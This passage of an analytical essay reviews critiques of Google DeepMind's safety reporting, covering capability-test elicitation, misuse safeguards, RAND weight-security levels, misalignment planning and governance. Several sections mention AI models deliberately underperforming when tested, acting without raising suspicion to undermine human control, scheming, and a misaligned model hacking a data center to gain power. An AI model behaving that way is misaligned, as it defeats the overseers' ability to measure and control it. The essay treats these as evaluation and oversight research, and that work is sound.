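It first reported a score of about 0.15, based on single attempts. It later recalculated the result for the same model with METR's method, which allows several attempts, and the score rose to about 0.72.

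A simpler case shows why the number of attempts matters so much. If a model succeeds at a task 10% of the time, it fails ten independent attempts in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so it succeeds at least once about 65% of the time. This example doesn't reproduce DeepMind's scoring, because RE-Bench gives graded scores and the example counts only success or failure. Real attempts also aren't fully independent. If a model fails because it lacks some knowledge, trying again may not help.

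Whether the higher number is right depends on the use. Stein-Perlman argued that people can often make several attempts or easily pick the best output. He also endorsed an argument Anthropic once made for counting one success in ten as a pass: a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved to succeed much more often. But someone who can't tell a good output from a bad one gains little from having ten. DeepMind later accounted for this in its own scoring by averaging the runs on the one RE-Bench problem where the model can't see its score, and so can't pick its best run.

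When Google corrected the card, it changed the headline score to 0.73 but kept the verdict and the statement that the model achieves roughly 10–30% of human expert performance on average. These figures can both be correct if the score reflects the best of several runs and the percentage reflects a typical run. But the reported score had risen almost fivefold without changing the verdict, and Google didn't say what score would have changed it.

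### How DeepMind compared with OpenAI and Anthropic

Most of these faults were common to all three companies. The table combines Stein-Perlman's criticisms with the STREAM study's finding on human scores.

| Fault in the 2025 reports | DeepMind | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't explain why its biology results indicated safety | Yes | Yes | Yes, for Claude Sonnet 4 |
| Left its reasoning on cyber risk unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes |
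| Gave no human scores for the virology test | Yes | No | No |
| Counted only one attempt on AI research tests | At first | Yes | Yes |

Only the missing human scores were unique to DeepMind, and it did better than the other two labs on repeated attempts. Some of Stein-Perlman's harshest examples were about its rivals. OpenAI's Deep Research model solved 70% of the professional-level cyber challenges, yet OpenAI said its models couldn't do well enough on them to be dangerous. Anthropic reported a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of RE-Bench, although METR had already measured 0.51 for the older Sonnet 3.6.

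DeepMind also gets no credit in either post for the best-documented part of its model card, the tests of whether a model could undermine human control. DeepMind published the tests themselves, reported success rates over 50 trials, and compared some results with human performance. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 2 of 5 challenges on acting without raising suspicion and 2 of 11 on understanding its own situation.

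### Whether the tests matter

These criticisms matter less if nobody acts on the test results. In the comments under the June post, Stein-Perlman answered the question "So what?" by saying he didn't know. He wrote that dangerous-capability tests might not really matter, because he didn't expect them to have much effect on companies' safeguards or release decisions. He also saw little sign that they helped governments. He ran AI Safety Claims Analysis anyway because testing is a crucial part of preparing for more dangerous models, and companies were doing it poorly and describing it misleadingly.

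This concession weakens the case for treating a bad report as a major safety failure. But DeepMind's cyber result is a small counterexample. DeepMind says that crossing the alert threshold led it to plan more frequent tests and faster work on safeguards.

Another commenter defended high thresholds on the grounds that existing tests don't require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model can match experts on them and still be much less useful in practice. That would make poor elicitation less of a problem. The argument is reasonable, and a company that accepts it could include it in its report.

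### What the later reports added

DeepMind's next major report, the *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (November 2025), answered the complaint about elicitation fairly well. According to the report, the model could run commands and scripts and search the web during cyber tests. The model made between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and DeepMind counted a challenge as solved if at least one attempt succeeded. With 200 independent attempts, even a model with a 1% success rate per attempt would solve a challenge about 87% of the time. For RE-Bench, DeepMind allowed 16 attempts of two hours each.

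Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard cyber challenges. The report gives 6 of 12 for Gemini 2.5 models, up from 4 in the original model card. The increase fits Stein-Perlman's prediction that better elicitation would raise the score, but DeepMind doesn't explain it, and the higher figure might come from a different version of the model.

Comparisons with humans improved only partly. Experts compared the model's help with weapons scenarios with what someone could find on the internet, and DeepMind considered early results from an external laboratory trial with novices. The multiple-choice chart still compares Gemini only with other Gemini models.

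DeepMind still didn't publish its thresholds, and the cyber result shows why that matters. In spring 2025, it explained that Gemini 2.5 Pro was below the CCL because it failed most of the hard challenges. Gemini 3 Pro passed 11 of the 12, but DeepMind concluded that it was also below the CCL because it couldn't complete any of 13 new challenges that simulate whole attacks. That conclusion may well be right, since the new challenges are more realistic and DeepMind says it developed them because it expected the old ones to become too easy. But readers of the first card couldn't have known that a score of 11 out of 12 wouldn't be enough to reach the CCL.

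Something similar happened in biology. Deep Think, a later version of Gemini 2.5, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Gemini 3 Pro outscored Deep Think on a cloning test but did not reach the threshold, because DeepMind had revised its framework in between. The company says the revised framework is better calibrated to real-world harm, but outsiders can't check this because it published neither the old threshold nor the new one.

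DeepMind's reporting didn't improve steadily. For the next model, the company ran its framework tests but published only a quick summary, according to *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*.

The reporting on Gemini 4 is much more extensive. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced Google's approach in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages. It has sections on elicitation, outside testing, and whether the model notices that it is being tested and deliberately underperforms. It also covers AI research at Google, which is more direct evidence of whether AI speeds up such research than a score on five RE-Bench problems. It finds that AI has automated some components but has not significantly accelerated the work from end to end.

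*Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* points out that, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk, DeepMind doesn't explain how the "significant" harm of its tracked level differs from the "severe" harm of its critical capability level (CCL).

### What an outsider can infer

Outsiders can learn more from a high score in one of these reports than from a low one. If Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 hard challenges, it can do at least that much, barring errors or shortcuts in the test, and someone with better tools may get it to do more. DeepMind found shortcuts in two of the 11 and judged that the model could probably have solved both without them. A low score might reflect the model's limits or the testers' methods, and outsiders can't tell which if the report includes little about elicitation.

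Comparisons between models are also informative if the method stays the same, and the jump from 6 to 11 on the hard cyber challenges is difficult to dismiss. But an outsider can't work out how far a model is from a CCL. DeepMind's experts judge this from scores, qualitative testing and estimates of real-world harm, and a reader who sees only some of that evidence can't tell whether other experts would agree.

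## Its judgement of security, safeguards, misalignment planning and governance

In spring 2025, DeepMind defended Gemini 2.5 Pro on the grounds that it lacked dangerous capabilities. On August 27, Stein-Perlman (2025) pointed out in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* that DeepMind, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI now all said their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities. Models with these capabilities could substantially help extremists, though not states, make biological weapons. The companies therefore relied on safeguards to justify releasing them.

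Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (August 1, 2025) reported that the model, which explores several hypotheses in parallel before it answers, had reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. DeepMind based this mainly on the model's general capabilities and on the judgment of 15 experts, eight internal and seven external, who had worked through attack scenarios with it. The experts estimated that it gave substantial help with some parts of an attack, compared with searching the web. DeepMind hadn't yet decided whether the model had reached the Critical Capability Level (CCL) itself, and added safeguards as a precaution.

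### Safeguards against misuse

To stop customers from misusing a model, companies mostly rely on classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests or answers and block the dangerous ones. Stein-Perlman wrote that DeepMind used classifiers too, but hadn't even specified in its report that they block bad outputs, let alone how well they work. OpenAI and especially Anthropic had published a reasonable outline of their safeguards and decent evidence that these were robust, though he didn't think either had made a complete case for safety. xAI said it had deployed "filters" without explaining what they were, and its model still answered direct requests about making sarin gas.

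The model card supports him on the most important point. Google DeepMind refers to "model-level and system-level interventions" that stop dangerous answers, but doesn't say what they are. It mentions safety filtering only in a general list of measures that covers all kinds of harmful content. Red teams (people who try to break safeguards) tested the safeguards against jailbreaks. DeepMind doesn't report how often the jailbreaks succeeded, so a reader can't tell how long a skilled attacker would need to get past the safeguards.

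His phrase "almost no information" is a little harsh on the monitoring, which DeepMind does describe. An automated system reviews usage after the fact, people including weapons experts check what it flags, and DeepMind can disable the account. DeepMind argues that building a weapon would take many conversations over a long period, so it would have many chances to notice. That is a sensible argument for monitoring as a second line of defense, although DeepMind gives no figures for how much misuse the system catches.

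The risk of helping attackers doesn't explain why DeepMind published no evidence that the safeguards work, since two of its rivals had managed to.

Stein-Perlman ranked misuse through a company's own service as a smaller problem than stolen weights or misaligned models. An attacker refused by one company can turn to models with weaker safeguards or public weights, and if misuse became serious, companies could stop offering their models widely. He examined safeguards against misuse largely because they are the easy part, and a company that is opaque about them gives outsiders less reason to trust it with the harder problems.

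### Security on RAND's scale

Safeguards on a company's service do nothing once somebody has stolen the model's weights, as Google DeepMind (2025) acknowledged when it introduced version 2.0 of its framework.

RAND (2024), a nonprofit research organization, interviewed 32 experts and defined five security levels for model weights. Each level describes the attacks a system can probably withstand.

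| Level | Attacks it can probably stop | Typical attackers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyists, and experienced hackers attacking at random |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | Individual professionals, and capable groups if the target is a low priority |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Major criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
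| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | Leading states, with teams dedicated to one target |

RAND also lists the measures it considers the minimum for each level, and each level includes all the measures from lower levels. It doesn't intend these lists as a formal standard, and warns that judging which real systems meet them is difficult and even controversial.

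DeepMind said that its security was already aligned with SL2, the level its framework required for this CCL. Stein-Perlman noted that DeepMind gave no justification, but he found the claim "totally credible". He thought SL2 was too low, and that current models needed SL3, because criminals might steal the weights and publish them or let them spread some other way.

RAND's definitions support Stein-Perlman. SL2 doesn't cover insiders, whom RAND considers one of the biggest risks for a system at that level. It covers capable hacker groups only when they aren't trying very hard, so it wouldn't cover a group that specifically wanted Deep Think's weights. But he didn't present the shortfall as an emergency. He thought biological risk would increase only "somewhat" if current models spread to extremists.

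DeepMind has since moved closer to his position. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April 2026 version recommends "Security Level 2+" for the misuse CCLs. This level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers, the main groups that SL3 covers and SL2 doesn't.

Stein-Perlman worried more about future models. If a company built an AI that greatly sped up AI research, and a competitor or foreign state could steal it immediately, the company couldn't slow down to make the AI safe without risking being overtaken by whoever had the copy. He thought a company would need SL5 to avoid this. But he didn't want even a careful company to adopt SL5 alone, partly because less careful ones would still rush. If SL5 was too expensive, he wanted companies to be substantially more secure than their rivals and ready to demonstrate it, to say openly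 that rushing had made security bad, and to try to coordinate on improving it.

None of the four companies met this standard. The table summarizes his judgments in August 2025.

| Company | Security at the time | Plans for stronger security |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Adequate if its claims are true, but it excludes many insiders | Protection against states, without a detailed plan and not on track |
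| OpenAI | Probably slightly above SL2, with nothing substantive disclosed | Will write a higher standard later |
| DeepMind | SL2, credible but too low | Up to SL4, and only for AI that can fully automate AI research |
| xAI | Claims to stop motivated attackers other than states, which is "very implausible" | None stated |

DeepMind claimed less about its security than Anthropic or xAI, and its claim was the only one Stein-Perlman accepted outright. Anthropic said it was highly protected against organized criminals and corporate spies. But just before it had to meet its own standard, it had excluded insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Stein-Perlman thought this undermined the whole claim, because many outsiders can hack an insider's account.

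He was slightly unfair to DeepMind when he wrote that only Anthropic said it wanted to protect against states. By RAND's definition, SL4 stops most standard operations by state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies, so DeepMind's plan did include some protection against states. The plan didn't cover their top-priority operations, which are likely to target AI research.

### Whether the scores underrate Google

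The strongest objection to AI Lab Watch's view of DeepMind's security came from Dan Hendrycks, director of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. After the 2024 launch, he commented that the security scores looked suspicious and might even be reversed. Good security takes years to build, and large technology companies have long had to protect their cloud customers, while OpenAI and Anthropic were start-ups. Another commenter noted that Google reliably uses physical security keys for logins, unlike some other companies.

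Stein-Perlman shared the impression that Google was more secure and asked for public criteria that would capture this. The second commenter thought somebody could perhaps write a checklist but wasn't sure what would be on it.

A few weeks later, DeepMind published the first version of its framework and placed its current security at level 0 on a scale from 0 to 4. Stein-Perlman wrote in *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* that this surprised him, because everyone said Google had great security and he had assumed it was already around level 2 or 3. Rohin Shah replied for DeepMind that the framework left out many measures because Google already had them, such as an insider threat program and advanced red-teaming, both from Level 3 of RAND's interim report. Shah added that he didn't personally know the details.

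These statements can be reconciled. DeepMind's scale mostly measured which of its own developers could access the weights, so a company could have excellent defenses against outsiders and still be at level 0 if many of its researchers had access. Two measures from Level 3 also don't amount to SL3, which requires dozens of measures in RAND's final report. So Google can be more secure than the start-ups and still fall short of what Stein-Perlman thought the models needed. RAND also names Google among the organizations that have suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security.

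The SL2 claim doesn't show how good Google's security is, either, because DeepMind said that it met the level its framework required, and it may well exceed that level in some respects. A speaker in *Security*, a talk about protecting data centers and model weights, estimated that most leading labs were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with perhaps a few starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that this was an estimate because the labs' levels weren't public.

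The later scorecard from AI Lab Watch (2025) instead measured preparation for SL5-level attacks, and DeepMind's 5% was the highest score of any company. Hendrycks's complaint about the ranking therefore no longer applied, but Google got almost no credit in the new category for being good at ordinary security.

### Planning for misalignment

Stein-Perlman worried most about a badly misaligned model inside the company hacking the data center or otherwise getting around safety measures to gain power. He wrote that DeepMind had "a good abstract plan" for misalignment, but that the plan wasn't credible without more detail or transparency, especially because DeepMind had disclosed so little about security and misuse.

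That last inference is weaker than it seems, because DeepMind had been much more open about misalignment than about misuse. It had published its tests of whether a model could undermine human control, and reported that Deep Think solved 3 of 11 challenges on understanding its own situation and 1 of 4 on acting without raising suspicion. But those tests only show what a model can do today. He wanted detail on what DeepMind would do with a model that passed them.

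He was harder on the other companies. Anthropic promised only that, once its AI could replace an entry-level remote researcher, it would write an argument that the risks were acceptable, although he thought it was doing some good work on the problem. OpenAI's plan offered both reasonable and confused ways to show that a system was safe, and he expected OpenAI to choose the confused ones. He considered xAI's plan deeply confused because it measured how often a model lies or flatters the user, which would miss a model that schemes subtly. DeepMind's was the only one of the four plans that he called good, even in the abstract. He thought most of the plans were so vague that a company could claim to comply while being unsafe.

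In June 2026, DeepMind added to its plan by publishing a roadmap for monitoring and containing AI agents that might be misaligned, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents*. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) reviewed DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. They praised DeepMind for publishing the argument, but found problems that limited its usefulness for decisions and couldn't tell whether it had influenced the model's release.

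### Governance

In 2024, AI Lab Watch scored companies on internal governance. According to Hendrycks, the score depended heavily on whether a company was a nonprofit or a public benefit corporation, which is a business with a social purpose written into its charter. Whistleblower policies seemed to earn 30% of the points, and not using non-disparagement agreements, which stop people from criticizing the company, seemed to earn another 20%. Having a chief risk officer or an internal audit committee earned no points.

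Hendrycks thought this missed what makes Google different, because older and larger companies have many constraints and processes, and their leaders can't make decisions alone as easily as a start-up's can. He also considered their chief executives easier to fire than OpenAI's, and their boards less dependent on the founders than Anthropic's. Stein-Perlman found the feedback very helpful and partly agreed with it, but said he disagreed with some of its factual claims.

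However, constraints on leaders don't necessarily improve safety. A board can fire a chief executive for falling behind as well as for recklessness, and a slow approval process can delay safeguards as well as products. Employees' objections may also have little effect. The Future of Life Institute's *Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes repeated conflicts at Google between management and employees who raised ethical or scientific objections.

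By early 2025, Stein-Perlman had little faith in formal governance at any AI company. He advised readers to "basically model all of the companies as doing whatever leadership wants". His examples were OpenAI's nonprofit, which he thought Sam Altman probably controlled, and the trust that helps govern Anthropic, which didn't seem to him to be working well. He gave no example from DeepMind, so he was applying a general presumption to Google rather than reporting how it makes decisions.

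The 2025 scorecard has no governance category. If every company does what its leaders want, its legal structure is not very informative, so leaving the category out makes sense. But the omission also leaves Hendrycks's argument unaddressed in the later scores. On the site, Stein-Perlman acknowledged only in general terms that his criteria weren't exhaustive and that some important variables were hard to measure.

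DeepMind describes a more formal process. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) says that its Responsibility and Safety Council monitors emerging risks, reviews safety assessments and puts safeguards in place. For Deep Think, the council saw results from evaluators outside the development team, reviewed the safety case for weapons risks before launch, and made the release decision. If the council can refuse a release in practice, it is a meaningful check. But it is an internal body, and DeepMind doesn't say in the model card who sits on it or whether its members disagreed.

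### What outsiders can verify

Misuse safeguards are the easiest of these to check, because anyone with access to a model can try to bypass them, as the sarin requests showed for xAI. As with capability tests, outsiders learn more from a successful attempt than from a failed one, because a success proves that the safeguard can be bypassed.

On governance, outsiders know that the council exists and what DeepMind says it does. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2026 that the frameworks of five leading companies, including DeepMind, sometimes lacked clear decision authority and genuinely independent audits. DeepMind has become more open about who tests its models, including Gemini 3, and in December 2025 Isaac and Larter named Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the testers.

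Security is the hardest to check. The lack of any known theft of Gemini's weights is weak evidence of good security, because according to RAND most advanced intruders remain undetected for years, and states' most sophisticated attacks rarely become public. But RAND's measures for SL2 include mandatory external reviews. If DeepMind meets SL2 in full, outside reviewers have already examined its security, and DeepMind could name them and publish at least a summary of their findings.
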